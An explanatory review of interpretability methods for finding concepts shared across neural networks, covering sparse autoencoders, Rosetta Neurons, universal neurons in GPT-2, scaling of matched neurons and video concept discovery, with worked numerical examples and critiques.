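# Finding Shared Concepts Across Neural Networks: The Limits of Post-hoc and Modality-Specific Methods

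## What it means for two networks to share a concept

A neural network passes an input, such as a photograph, through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called its activation for that input, and each position in the list is a neuron. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what networks compute internally, look for concepts, which are patterns in activations that respond to something a person would recognise, such as dog faces, the colour yellow or printed letters. Some of these researchers ask whether different networks have concepts in common. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) argue in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* that this question matters in practice because the number of capable networks keeps growing and nobody can manage their risks by studying each one in isolation.

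The obstacle is that activations from different networks do not correspond neuron by neuron. DINOv2 is a vision model trained on unlabeled images, while CLIP was trained to match images with their captions. *SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) compares large versions of the two, in which DINOv2 represents a photograph as 1,024 numbers and CLIP represents it as 768. The numbers also have no shared order, so neuron 12 in DINOv2 does not correspond to neuron 12 in CLIP.

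### Neurons, directions and mixed features

Even if two layers had the same number of neurons, comparing them neuron by neuron would not help much, because the order of the neurons is arbitrary. In their survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) write a layer's activations as a matrix with one row per input and one column per neuron. Reordering the columns doesn't change what the network computes, as long as the next layer's connections are reordered to match. Most similarity measures therefore ignore the order, but researchers disagree about what else a measure should ignore. Some would treat two sets of activations as equivalent whenever an invertible linear map turns one into the other. Others allow only rotations, reflections and reorderings, arguing that training is sensitive to more general linear maps.

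In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) tested whether two networks of the same design differ only in the order of their neurons. They trained pairs of networks from different random starting points, reordered the neurons of one to match the other as closely as possible, and measured the correlation between the two. It was far below 1 and hardly changed when they made the networks up to 32 times wider. Except in the narrowest networks, untrained pairs matched better than trained pairs.

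Individual neurons still matter within each network, even though training does not lead every network to the same neuron axes. In a second experiment, the same team took a small image classifier with 92% accuracy, rotated the activations of its layers one after another, and retrained the later layers each time. The later layers could not compensate for the rotation, and the network performed about as badly as one with untrained early layers.

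Another problem with comparing single neurons is that many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, give the example of a neuron that fires for parts of cats and parts of cars. The leading explanation is superposition, which Elhage and collaborators developed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). A network can store more features than it has neurons if each feature has a direction in activation space, which is a weighted combination of neurons, and the directions overlap. The overlap does little harm as long as most features are absent from most inputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the architecture fixes the neuron axes while training determines the feature directions, so the two need not coincide.

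Comparing networks neuron by neuron can understate what they share, even when their features are identical, because their neurons may combine those features differently. In an example from Longon and colleagues, one network's neurons combine features 1 and 2, then 3 and 4, and so on, while another network's neurons combine 2 and 3, then 4 and 5. If the features are uncorrelated and every neuron weights its two equally, the best-matched pair of neurons correlates at only 0.5. If one network has a neuron that represents a single feature and the other blends that feature equally with two more, those neurons correlate at 1/√3, or about 0.58. A researcher who treated these correlations as the fraction of features shared would conclude that the networks share roughly half their features, when they actually share all of them.

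The same paper reports that such arrangements arise in practice, at least in toy networks. In its experiments, pairs of networks learned to store 64 features in 8, 16 or 32 neurons, with only the random start differing within a pair. For the features that both networks had stored, almost no neuron in one had a correlation above 0.5 with any neuron in the other.

### Dictionary learning and the TopK sparse autoencoder

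If the meaningful units are directions, a method has to find the directions. Dictionary learning does this by approximating the activations as a product of two matrices:

A ≈ ZD

Here A holds the activations for n inputs, with one row of d numbers per input. D is the dictionary, whose m rows are directions in the network's activation space. Z holds the codes, n rows of m numbers that give the amount of each dictionary vector used to rebuild each activation. To be useful, the codes must be sparse, with nearly all entries zero, so that a few vectors account for each input. Also, m is usually larger than d so that the dictionary can contain more concepts than there are neurons. Thasarathan and colleagues used 6,144 dictionary vectors for activations of at most 768 numbers.

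A sparse autoencoder is a small network that carries out this factorisation. Its encoder turns an activation into a code and its decoder, which is the dictionary, turns the code back into an approximate activation. Each of the m positions in the code is a latent. In the version that most of the newer methods build on, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, applied to GPT-4, the code z for an activation a is

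z = TopK(W(a − b))

and the reconstruction is zD + b. W is the encoder's weight matrix and b an offset that training adjusts along with the weights. TopK keeps the K largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training minimises the squared difference between a and its reconstruction.

In a small example, the activation is a = (3, 5, 2), the dictionary has four vectors, K = 2, there is no offset, and the encoder uses the dictionary vectors themselves as its weights. Each latent's score is then the sum of the products of matching entries in the activation and that latent's dictionary vector.

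| Latent | Dictionary vector | Score | After TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| 2 | (0, 0, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | −0.6 | 0 |
| 4 | (0.6, 0, −0.8) | 0.2 | 0 |

The decoder adds 5.8 times the first vector to 2 times the second, which gives (3.48, 4.64, 2) with a squared error of 0.36. The first neuron has a positive weight in latents 1, 3 and 4. If those latents stood for dog faces, wheels and stripes, the neuron's activation would rise for all three. Someone who watched only that neuron would call it polysemantic, even though each latent responds to one thing.

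Makhzani and Frey proposed the TopK rule in *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013), before it was used in interpretability. Sparse autoencoders for language models initially used a penalty on the sum of the code's values instead. This penalty also shrinks every active value towards zero, and researchers have to adjust it by trial and error to get the number of active latents they want. With TopK, they set that number directly. Some implementations also replace negative values with zero, as *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) does for a vision model, but Gao and colleagues found that this made no visible difference to training, because the K largest values are nearly always positive.

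They also had trouble with dead latents, which are positions in the code that stop activating during training and never activate again. Up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures, but 7% died with them in the largest autoencoder, which had 16 million latents. A live latent is still only a candidate concept, because someone has to look at the inputs that activate it and judge whether they have anything in common.

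Sparse autoencoders deal with polysemanticity, but the order of their latents is still arbitrary. If one is trained on DINOv2 and another on CLIP, latent 12 in the first is no more related to latent 12 in the second than neuron 12 in DINOv2 is to neuron 12 in CLIP. The latents must either be matched afterwards or aligned during training.

There is a theoretical case for recovering features from each network separately and matching them afterwards. Longon and colleagues show that if two networks mix the same features, the features are sparse enough, the mixing is well behaved and the recovery is exact, then the features recovered from each network are the same apart from order and sign. In their toy networks with 32 neurons, replacing neurons with the latents of separately trained autoencoders pushed the matching score towards 1. With 8 neurons the score fell, possibly because the two networks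 had stored few of the same features. Real autoencoders fall well short of exact recovery. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) cites work by Paulo and Belrose in which identically trained autoencoders learned different features.

### Why the inputs have to be paired

Within a single network, a researcher can compare two dictionaries by measuring the angles between their vectors, since both sets lie in the same space. This is not possible between DINOv2 and CLIP, because one dictionary's vectors have 1,024 entries and the other's have 768. However, the two networks' activation matrices can share rows. Running both networks on the same N photographs in the same order gives every neuron or latent a column of N responses, whatever the width of its layer, and these columns can be compared across the networks.

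Suppose a neuron in one network responds to five photographs with 0.1, 2.0, 0.0, 1.8 and 0.2, and a neuron in another network responds to the same five with 0.3, 5.1, 0.2, 4.4 and 0.4. The scales differ, but the responses rise and fall together, with a correlation above 0.99. If the second and fourth photographs are the ones with dogs, this is reasonable initial evidence of a shared dog concept. But if the second neuron's responses were listed in the wrong order, as 5.1, 0.3, 4.4, 0.2 and 0.4, the correlation would be about −0.72, even though neither neuron had changed.

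Pairing can be looser or stricter than giving each model the same photograph. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues require only related representations of the same underlying thing, so an image given to DINOv2 can pair with its caption given to CLIP's text encoder. Thasarathan and colleagues are stricter and compare vision models patch by patch, a patch being one of the small squares into which such models divide an image. DINOv2's patch grid did not match that of the other two models, so they interpolated it to match. They also discarded the summary vector that two of the three models add for the whole image, because the third has none.

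Some recent methods align embedding spaces without relying on paired examples. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) presents vec2vec, which translates text embeddings (the vectors that a model assigns to whole passages) from one model's space to another's without needing any passage embedded by both. Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and Liu (2026), in *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching*, use only the shapes of the two clouds of points, and their method equals supervised results with few or no pairs on tasks such as matching words across languages. These methods align whole spaces but do not by themselves identify which concept in one corresponds to which in the other. *mini-vec2vec* (2025), a simpler successor to vec2vec, describes alignment as straightforward with paired sentences and "much harder" without them.

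### The criticism of earlier methods

Two papers from 2025 argue against most earlier methods for finding shared concepts. Thasarathan and colleagues, who presented their USAE method at the International Conference on Machine Learning that year, describe most current techniques as "post-hoc", because these analyse each model on its own and look for matching concepts only afterwards, at a high computational cost. They name three drawbacks of this approach.

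- The approach scales poorly.
- It forgoes the efficiency of gradient-based training, in which a computer repeatedly adjusts all of a method's parameters in whatever direction reduces the error.
- It rules out translation between models within one concept space. With no common code, nobody can encode one network's activation for a photograph and decode from it an estimate of another's.

The SPARC paper, which Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, lists four methods in its related-work section: Rosetta Neurons, which pairs neurons in vision models; Rosetta Concepts, which clusters features in video models; a method by Kondapaneni and colleagues that compares models through interpretable visual concepts; and SHARCS, which places concepts from several kinds of data in a shared space. It then says, "Most of these techniques operate post-hoc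 or depend on modality-specific heuristics." A modality is a kind of data, such as images, video or text, and a modality-specific heuristic is a step that assumes a particular kind, such as cutting the input into patches.

That sentence makes a fairly weak claim. "Most" implies that at least one of the four methods has neither fault, but the sentence doesn't name it. "Or" means that a method need have only one of the two faults, and the sentence doesn't specify which method has which. The same paper describes SHARCS as spanning modalities, so it is hard to call that method modality-specific. The two papers also criticize slightly different sets of work. Both name Rosetta Neurons and Rosetta Concepts, but the third work that Thasarathan and colleagues cite is the one that proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, the idea that large models are converging on a shared representation of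 the world. Neither passage gives timings or accuracy figures, so the criticism has to be judged by how each method works.

"Post-hoc" also needs defining. In one ordinary sense, it means analysing a network after it has been trained. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) uses the word this way in its title, for a method that builds a classifier with readable concepts on top of existing visual representations. The critics' own methods, USAE and SPARC, are also post-hoc in this sense. For SPARC, Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues leave DINOv2 and CLIP unchanged, compute and store their activations once, and train only the encoders and decoders of the shared code.

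The criticism of post-hoc methods relies on a narrower meaning of "post-hoc", which is extracting concepts from each network separately and only then pairing them. Thasarathan and colleagues state this meaning explicitly, and *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* makes the same distinction. It contrasts matching dictionary vectors after training with crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders trained jointly on several sources that "sidestep matching by tying the dictionaries". This narrower meaning is supposed to separate the older methods from the newer ones.

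The people criticizing these methods are also proposing alternatives, so they have an incentive to emphasize what earlier methods lack. That is a reason to check their claims against the methods, but not to assume the claims are wrong. The criticism of Rosetta Concepts, at least, comes from people who helped build it, since Matthew Kowal and Konstantinos Derpanis worked on both Rosetta Concepts and USAE.

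## Matching individual neurons by their correlations

The most direct way to look for shared concepts is to compare neurons by their responses to the same inputs, without using dictionaries. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, did this with four image classifiers that had the same design and training data but different random starting weights. All four classified about 59% of test photographs correctly. The networks were convolutional, so a neuron here means a channel, a detector that the network applies at every position in an image to produce a grid of values called an activation map. The team correlated each neuron in one network with every neuron in the same layer of another, over all images and positions.

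Li and colleagues then paired the neurons under looser and looser rules. The strictest, one-to-one matching, gave every neuron its own partner and maximised the total correlation. A looser rule gave each neuron its most correlated partner, even if another neuron already had it. Most neurons got the same partner under both rules, but when the partners differed, the one-to-one partner was often much less correlated. They suspected that the two networks have different numbers of neurons for the same thing. If one network has six neurons for faces and the other has five, one-to-one matching has to pair the sixth with an almost unrelated neuron.

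Even under the looser rule, many neurons had no counterpart with a correlation above 0.5. The share was 17% in the first layer, 37% in the second, 63% in the third, 92% in the fourth and 75% in the fifth.

To find one-to-many matches, the team predicted each neuron in one network from a weighted sum of neurons in the other, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. With the penalty, each prediction used an average of 4.7 neurons in the first layer and 2.5 in the second, with some loss of accuracy. In the deeper layers the predictions were poor even without the penalty, and the team could not fully explain why. To find many-to-many matches, they clustered the neurons of both networks together. One cluster contained four neurons from the first network and three from the second, all of which responded to green objects.

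Li and colleagues concluded that networks learn some features reliably and others only sometimes. The evidence for the reliably learned features is stronger, because a correlation near 1 between two neurons is hard to explain unless both networks learned the same feature. A neuron without a partner, however, may represent a feature that the other network spreads over several neurons.

That study compared only corresponding layers of identical designs. *Concept Evolution in Deep Learning Training* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2023) removes both restrictions with ConceptEvo, a system for observing how concepts form during training. ConceptEvo gives each neuron in one fully trained base model a vector, placing neurons close together if the same images activate them strongly. It then fits a vector to each image, so that averaging the vectors of a neuron's top images, the ones that activate it most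 strongly, roughly gives the neuron's vector. To place a neuron from another model, ConceptEvo averages the vectors of that neuron's top images. In the resulting space, dog-face neurons from three different architectures are close together.

ConceptEvo depends on what the base model covers. If a new neuron's top images are not among any base neuron's top images, ConceptEvo has to estimate those images' vectors indirectly, from the base neurons that they activate together with other images. It also discards most of the available information, because it uses only the images that activate a neuron most.

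### The Rosetta Neurons procedure

*Rosetta Neurons* (2023), by Amil Dravid, Yossi Gandelsman, Alexei Efros and Assaf Shocher, went back to correlating full responses, but across models that had little in common. Five of the eight models take images as input: a standard classifier, two versions of DINO (a predecessor of DINOv2), CLIP, and MAE, which learned by filling in hidden parts of pictures. The other three are generative adversarial networks (GANs), which turn a vector of random numbers into an image. A Rosetta Neuron is a set of two or more neurons in different models whose activations correlate positively over many inputs.

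A GAN can't take a photograph as input, so the procedure starts by having the GAN generate 1,600 images and recording the activation maps of all its channels. It then runs the same images through one of the five image-reading models and records that model's maps too.

Maps from different layers and models have different sizes. For each pair of neurons the program enlarges the smaller map to the size of the larger by bilinear interpolation, which fills in each new value from a weighted average of its neighbours. After that, every position in one map has a counterpart in the other. The similarity of neuron j in the GAN and neuron k in the other model is the ordinary correlation,

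r(j, k) = average over i and x of [(Gⱼ(i, x) − μⱼ) / σⱼ] × [(Dₖ(i, x) − μₖ) / σₖ]

where Gⱼ(i, x) is the activation of neuron j for image i at position x, Dₖ(i, x) is the same for neuron k, and μ and σ are each neuron's mean and standard deviation over all images and positions. Averaging over positions makes this a demanding comparison. Two neurons that both respond to pictures of dogs, one at the nose and the other at the tail, would not score well.

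The program then keeps a pair of neurons only if each is among the other's K most correlated partners, with K = 5. The paper calls these pairs "best buddies", though a more common name is mutual nearest neighbours.

The procedure extends this to several models by joining the pairs through the GAN. If GAN neuron 40 has a surviving partner in each of the other models, such as DINO and CLIP, then neuron 40 and its partners form one Rosetta Neuron. A concept missing from any one model, including the GAN, can't enter the list, however well the others agree on it.

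Finally, the program removes duplicates, since a GAN may have several neurons for edges or faces. It matches the GAN against itself with the same filter and merges any Rosetta Neurons whose GAN neurons are mutual nearest neighbours. Around 50 concepts typically remain for each dataset and set of models. They have no labels, so a person has to look at the maps to see what each one responds to. For pictures of people holding a tench, a kind of fish, the concepts included the fish, the person's head, hand and shirt, and features that are harder to name, such as contours and shading.

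### What the mutual filter discards

The filter removes accidental matches, but it can also remove good ones. Suppose models A and B have two neurons each, K = 1, and the correlations are as follows.

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| A2 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

A1's best partner is B1, but B1's best partner is A2. B2's best partner is A1, which is not mutual either. Only A2 and B1 are each other's best partners, so they are the only pair matched. A1 and B2 are left unmatched, even though A1 has correlations of 0.8 and 0.7.

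Whether this matters depends on what A1 represents. If A1 and A2 both detect dog faces, the pair A2–B1 already covers that concept. If A1 detects fur, that concept is missing from the results even though model B has a neuron that tracks it fairly well. One-to-one matching would have kept A1, because pairing A2 with B1 and A1 with B2 gives a total correlation of 1.6, while the other pairing gives 1.1. Raising K to 2 would also keep A1, but with only two neurons per model it would keep all four pairs, including the one at 0.3.

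The rule also has no minimum correlation, so two neurons can be each other's best partner and still be weakly correlated. A pair that passes the rule is therefore only a candidate for a shared concept.

### Testing the matched neurons

*Rosetta Neurons* tested its pairs on GAN inversion, the search for the random vector from which a GAN produces the closest copy of a given image. The usual search compares the copy with the original by perceptual similarity. The paper added a second term that rewarded vectors whose activation maps in the GAN resembled those of the matched neurons in the other models.

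On 5,000 ImageNet photographs, the average peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a measure of pixel-level accuracy, rose from 13.99 to 15.42 decibels. For a single image, a gain of that size would mean about 28% less squared error. LPIPS, a perceptual distance for which lower is better, fell from 0.48 to 0.46 with matches from all the models, but fell further, to 0.44, with matches from CLIP alone.

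So the matched neurons carry usable information about the image, but it's less clear that the gain comes from shared concepts. The authors attribute it to the extra term constraining the layout of the picture and keeping the search from getting stuck, and they did not compare this term with one built from badly matched neurons.

Their image edits are better evidence for individual concepts. They emptied the beer from a glass and took the food off a plate by lowering one or two matched maps and searching again for a suitable random vector. When they gave the procedure a photograph of a dog and used a GAN trained only on cats, they got a cat in the dog's pose. We would expect this if the matched neurons stand for noses, ears and outlines in both models. However, these are selected examples, so they don't show how often the method works.

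*Rosetta Neurons* also lists three limits. It can't match two GANs directly, because there is no simple way to make both generate the same image, so they have to be compared through a model that takes images as input. The method also failed on diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise over many steps. The authors guessed that the noisy image entering each step determines the result more than any particular neuron does. Finally, correlation can mislead. In one example, matched neurons in a GAN and in DINO appeared to detect a dog's tongue, but both also activated on a dog whose tongue was not visible, at the place where it would have been. The two networks do seem to share something, but the label "tongue" is wrong or at least incomplete.

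### Universal neurons in language models

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) applied a similar idea to text. They used 100 million tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process, to compare five copies of GPT-2, an early language model, that differed only in their random starting weights. They chose near-identical models to get a rough upper bound on how much overlap less similar models might have.

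When a neuron is compared with tens of thousands of neurons in another model, its highest correlation will be partly due to chance. To correct for this, the team also correlated each neuron with random mixtures of the neurons in each layer of the other model. They subtracted the highest correlation with a mixture from the highest correlation with a real neuron, then averaged the difference over the four other models. They called this average the excess correlation and classified neurons with a value above 0.5 as universal, though they acknowledged that the threshold was arbitrary.

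In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons qualified, a little over 1%. The share was 4.16% in the small GPT-2 and 1.26% in Pythia-160M, a model from another family. Neurons that matched well in one copy generally matched well in all of them. The universal neurons were also easier to interpret than most. They were usually inactive and occasionally very active, as expected of neurons that respond to a single thing. One activated when the previous token contained a comma, and another in medical text.

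In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) followed the small model through training. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.74% after 100,000 training steps to 5.71% after 300,000, and more than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at a later one. These percentages depend heavily on the threshold. At the last checkpoint, the share was 11.33% with a threshold of 0.4 and 2.41% with 0.6.

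Nandan and colleagues also set neurons' outputs to zero and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Zeroing the universal neurons changed the predictions substantially, while zeroing all the others changed them very little. Taken literally, this means that GPT-2's predictions hardly depend on about 94% of these neurons. This result is surprising enough that it needs replication before anyone relies on it.

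### Rosetta Neurons in larger models

By 2024, researchers had found matching neurons in a handful of vision models and in small language models. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) extended the search to language models with up to 30 billion parameters and vision models with up to 5 billion. Three of its four authors had worked on the 2023 paper.

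They kept the correlation and the mutual filter but changed most of what surrounds them.

| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Units compared | channels from all layers | neurons in the multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks of transformers |
| Partners allowed (K) | 5 | 1 |
| Image generator | GANs | one-step diffusion transformers |
| Images | 1,600 | 50,000 |
| Text | none | about 10 million tokens |
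| What they count | clustered concepts | matched neurons |

The image grid can't be used to match positions in text, and language models split text into tokens differently, so the fifth token in one model may not line up with the fifth token in another. The team instead located token boundaries in the underlying bytes, kept only those that both models share, and averaged each neuron's activations over the tokens between consecutive shared boundaries. If one model splits "unhappy" into "un" and "happy" while another keeps it as one token, the word becomes one position for both.

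The new study removes one of the limits from 2023 by matching neurons between diffusion models and image-reading models, including OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. These diffusion models generate an image in a single step, which fits the earlier guess that the repeated steps were the obstacle but doesn't prove it. The team also checked whether generated images distort the results by matching OpenCLIP with DINOv2 twice, once on real photographs and once on generated images. The generated images yielded about 93% as many matches, and the overlap between the two sets (the matches in both, divided by the matches in either) was roughly 0.8. So most matches appear with both kinds of image, but a fair number depend on which kind is used.

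Across four families of language models and three families of image-reading models, the number of matched neurons R grew with the average number of neurons N in the two models according to a power law,

R = cNᵅ

with an exponent α between about 0.5 and 0.7. If α is 0.6, a tenfold increase in neurons gives about four times as many matches, so the matched share falls to about 40% of what it was. Larger models have more neurons in common, but these neurons make up a smaller part of each model.

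Two controls suggest that the matching procedure does not create this trend by itself. Untrained networks produced few matches, and the number of matches did not grow systematically with network size. Only about 20 to 100 matches remained when the team shuffled the positions in one trained model's activations so that the inputs no longer corresponded. These remaining matches confirm that the filter lets some accidental pairs through. Allowing more partners per neuron increased the number of matches but left the exponents in a similar range.

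The power laws fit closely, with R² values around 0.99. However, each curve is based on only three to six model sizes, and a close straight-line fit to three points on a logarithmic plot isn't strong evidence. The similar exponents across all the curves are more persuasive than the fit of any one curve.

### Why the matched share might shrink

Dravid and colleagues explain the trend with a model of how a network divides its neurons among features. They rank features by importance and assume that the importance of the feature ranked r is proportional to r^(−β), with β greater than 1. Each feature has an isolation score sᵣ, which is the variance it contributes to the neuron where it stands out most, divided by the variance from everything else in that neuron. A score of 0 means that no neuron isolates the feature at all.

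The network's problem is then to choose the scores that maximise

Σ r^(−β) log(1 + sᵣ), subject to Σ sᵣ ≤ κN

where κ is a constant. The logarithm means that cleaning up a badly mixed feature helps more than polishing one that is already clean. The limit on the right grows in proportion to the number of neurons, because more neurons can isolate more features.

At the best solution, a little more isolation must be worth the same for every feature that receives any. That condition gives

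sᵣ = (r₀/r)^β − 1

for features ranked above a cutoff r₀, and zero for the rest. Adding up these scores shows that the total isolation grows roughly as r₀^β. Since the total available grows as N, the cutoff must grow as N^(1/β). The number of features above any fixed level of isolation grows at the same rate, which is slower than N because β is greater than 1.

Isolation matters for matching because the mixtures differ from network to network. If a feature has scores s and s′ in two networks, and everything else in the two neurons is unrelated, the neurons correlate at

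1 / √((1 + 1/s)(1 + 1/s′))

The correlation is 0.5 when both scores are 1, as in the example by Longon and colleagues, and 0.9 when both are 9.

If this explanation is right, the matched share can shrink even if larger models still represent the same features. The explanation is plausible but not yet well tested. It fits the observed exponents only if β is between about 1.4 and 2, and the team assumed that importance follows a power law instead of measuring this in real networks.

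The model also predicts that matched neurons should become cleaner as networks grow, while the rest become more mixed. The team found signs of this. In larger language models, matched neurons more strongly favoured a small set of output words, while other neurons showed almost no such preference at any size. For vision models, the team asked GPT-5.4 whether the top 20 images for a neuron shared a single visual feature. The share of "yes" answers rose with model size for matched neurons and fell for the others. GPT-5.4 is an imperfect judge, however. When the team asked it to predict which new images would activate a neuron, it was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

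In one case study, Dravid and colleagues used a single matched neuron from Pythia-6.9B to pick JavaScript functions out of a collection in six programming languages. The neuron achieved an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.98. An unmatched neuron that also seemed to respond to JavaScript scored 0.09, barely better than the 0.06 of random selection. The team had chosen both neurons beforehand using different text, so they did not tune the result to the test. But they compared only two neurons, so the result can't establish that matched neurons are generally this precise.

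DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, is an exception to this trend because its number of matched neurons did not grow steadily with model size. Dravid and colleagues suspect this is because its training adds constraints on the network's intermediate representations. If they are right, the number of neurons that two models appear to share depends partly on the training method, not only on the data or model size.

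Even this newer form of the method compares models only within one kind of data. The study matched language models with language models and vision models with vision models, because the correlation requires corresponding positions in the two models' inputs. Positions can be matched between two grids over the same photograph, or between two ways of splitting the same sentence into tokens, but not between a photograph and its caption.

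## Extracting concepts from each model and then matching them

Comparing single neurons can miss a concept that a network spreads over many of them. Two later methods avoid this by extracting concepts from each model as directions in its activation space before comparing the models. *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery* (Kowal, Dave and colleagues, 2024) looks for concepts that several video models share, which it calls Rosetta concepts. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) compares image models two at a time with a method called RSVC, and also looks for concepts that only one of the two models has.

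### Cutting videos into tubelets

Rosetta concepts depend on an extraction procedure called Video Transformer Concept Discovery (VTCD), which starts with one trained model and 30 randomly chosen videos. A video transformer divides a video into small blocks of space and time and represents each block as a vector. Within each layer, several attention heads compare the blocks with one another using vectors called keys. VTCD extracts concepts from the keys of every head in every layer.

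The program groups neighbouring blocks that have similar vectors, using a clustering algorithm (SLIC) that keeps every group connected. Each group is a tubelet, a region that can move from frame to frame, such as a hand reaching for a cup. It divides each video into about 12 tubelets and averages the vectors inside each one.

Earlier methods for still images choose regions from the pixels instead. *CRAFT* (2022), for example, uses random crops. Kowal and colleagues decided against this because a video contains far more possible regions than an image and regions based on colour may not match the way the model divides the scene.

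The next step groups the tubelets from all the videos into concepts. *CRAFT* does this with non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), a form of dictionary learning that allows no negative numbers. Transformer activations do include negative numbers, so VTCD uses a variant, convex NMF, which approximates the tubelets as

T ≈ TGC

T has one row of activations per tubelet. G forms weighted averages of T's columns, and the rows of C are the concepts. A measure of how well the clusters separate determines the number of concepts. Each concept also has a mask, the set of blocks its tubelets cover.

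### Ranking concepts by importance

A model may represent a concept that has little effect on its output. The usual way to test a concept's effect is to hide it and measure how much the model's performance falls. This works poorly for transformers, because small changes inside their attention layers have little effect on performance and different attention heads often carry the same information.

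Kowal and colleagues therefore hide a large random set of concepts at once, across all layers and heads, and repeat this thousands of times. They call the technique CRIS, for Concept Randomized Importance Sampling. The importance of concept i is

sᵢ = (1/K) Σ (P − Pₖ)

where K is the number of rounds, P is the model's performance with nothing hidden, and Pₖ is its performance in round k. The sum includes only the rounds that hid concept i. The team used 4,000 rounds for most models.

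Suppose two concepts carry the same information, so that accuracy falls by 30 points only when both are missing. Hiding either one alone has no effect, so the usual test would score both at zero. If each round of CRIS hides a random half of all concepts, both are missing in a quarter of the rounds, and each gets a score of 7.5. An irrelevant concept still scores 3.75, because it is also hidden in half of those rounds. CRIS scores are therefore useful for ranking concepts, but a score above zero does not prove that a concept matters.

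### Scoring the overlap between models

After running VTCD on each model separately, the program compares the concepts' masks on the same videos. For a tuple of D concepts, one from each of D models, the R-score is

R = |B₁ ∩ B₂ ∩ … ∩ B_D| / |B₁ ∪ B₂ ∪ … ∪ B_D|

where each B is a concept's mask. This is the intersection over union, the number of blocks that all the masks cover divided by the number that at least one covers. Because the score uses only locations, it doesn't matter that the models' vectors have different lengths.

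The R-score becomes stricter as more models are compared. Suppose four concepts each cover 10 blocks, all four cover the same 4 blocks, and their remaining blocks do not overlap. Any two of them have an R-score of 4/16, or 0.25, while all four together have an R-score of 4/28, or about 0.14.

The number of possible tuples grows quickly with the number of models, so the program uses two cutoffs to reduce the work. It keeps only the most important 15% of each model's concepts, and it requires an R-score above 0.15. It scores pairs first, then triples, then quadruples, and at each stage drops any concept that has no tuple scoring above 0.15. Dropping these concepts doesn't lose any quadruple that meets this cutoff. Adding a mask can only shrink the intersection and enlarge the union, so every pair and triple within a quadruple scores at least as high as the quadruple.

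The final list also includes concepts that only two or three of the models share, which the 2023 version of *Rosetta Neurons* would leave out.

### What four video models have in common

Kowal and colleagues applied the procedure to four models with different training.

| Model | Training |
|---|---|
| TCOW | following an object while other things hide it, in 4,000 computer-generated videos |
| VideoMAE (supervised) | classifying actions in real videos |
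| VideoMAE (self-supervised) | learning from the same videos without labels |
| InternVideo | matching videos and images with text |

The real videos for both versions of VideoMAE came from Something-Something-v2, a collection of about 221,000 clips of people handling objects. For the comparison, the team used clips of two actions from it, rolling something across a flat surface and dropping something behind something. TCOW needs an outline of the object to follow, so the team marked the most prominent object in each clip's first frame by hand.

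Forty quadruples passed the cutoffs. Their average R-score was 17.1, compared with 0.6 for all possible quadruples. Both numbers must be percentages, since R can't exceed 1. The cutoff alone guarantees an average above 15, so the gap is weaker evidence that the matches are significant than the team suggests. Shuffling the videos and counting how many quadruples still pass would be more informative. Dravid and colleagues later ran a similar test for neurons, shuffling positions instead of videos. An average of 17.1 also means that all four concepts in a typical match agree on only about a sixth of the area they cover together.

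The shared concepts differ with depth. In the early layers, they mostly divide the video into regions of space and time, regardless of what those regions contain. In the middle layers, all four models have concepts that follow individual objects, and all except TCOW have concepts that follow hands. Some deeper concepts respond to events. Three models pick out a container before an object drops into it, and two follow a held object until the hand releases it. InternVideo, which learned mostly from still images, lacks these event concepts. The self-supervised VideoMAE has some of them even though it was trained without action labels.

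These descriptions come from people looking at the masks, and overlap alone can't confirm them. Two concepts that both cover the upper left of the frame score highly, even if position is all they share. A concept for hands and a concept for held objects could also overlap a good deal. The R-score measures whether concepts are active in the same places, which doesn't establish that they respond to the same thing.

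### How faithful the video concepts are

To test whether the extracted concepts matter to each model, Kowal and colleagues removed them in order of importance. If the ranking is good, performance should fall quickly when the most important concepts are removed first and slowly when the least important are removed first. They compared VTCD with concepts made from random crops of the video. The scores below summarise performance as concepts are removed, so lower is better in the "most important first" columns and higher is better in the others.

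| Method | TCOW, most important first | TCOW, least important first | VideoMAE, most important first | VideoMAE, least important first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops, hiding one concept at a time | 0.174 | 0.274 | 0.240 | 0.300 |
| Random crops with CRIS | 0.166 | 0.284 | 0.157 | 0.607 |
| Tubelets with CRIS (VTCD) | 0.102 | 0.288 | 0.094 | 0.625 |

CRIS accounts for nearly all of VideoMAE's improvement, from 0.300 to 0.607, when the least important concepts are removed first. The tubelets add little in that test, but they help both models when the most important concepts are removed first.

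The team also used the ranking to remove the one-third of VideoMAE's attention heads that mattered least for recognising six kinds of spill. Accuracy on those six classes rose from 37.1% to 41.4%, and computation fell by about a third. The gain applies only to these classes, since the removed heads may be useful for recognising other actions.

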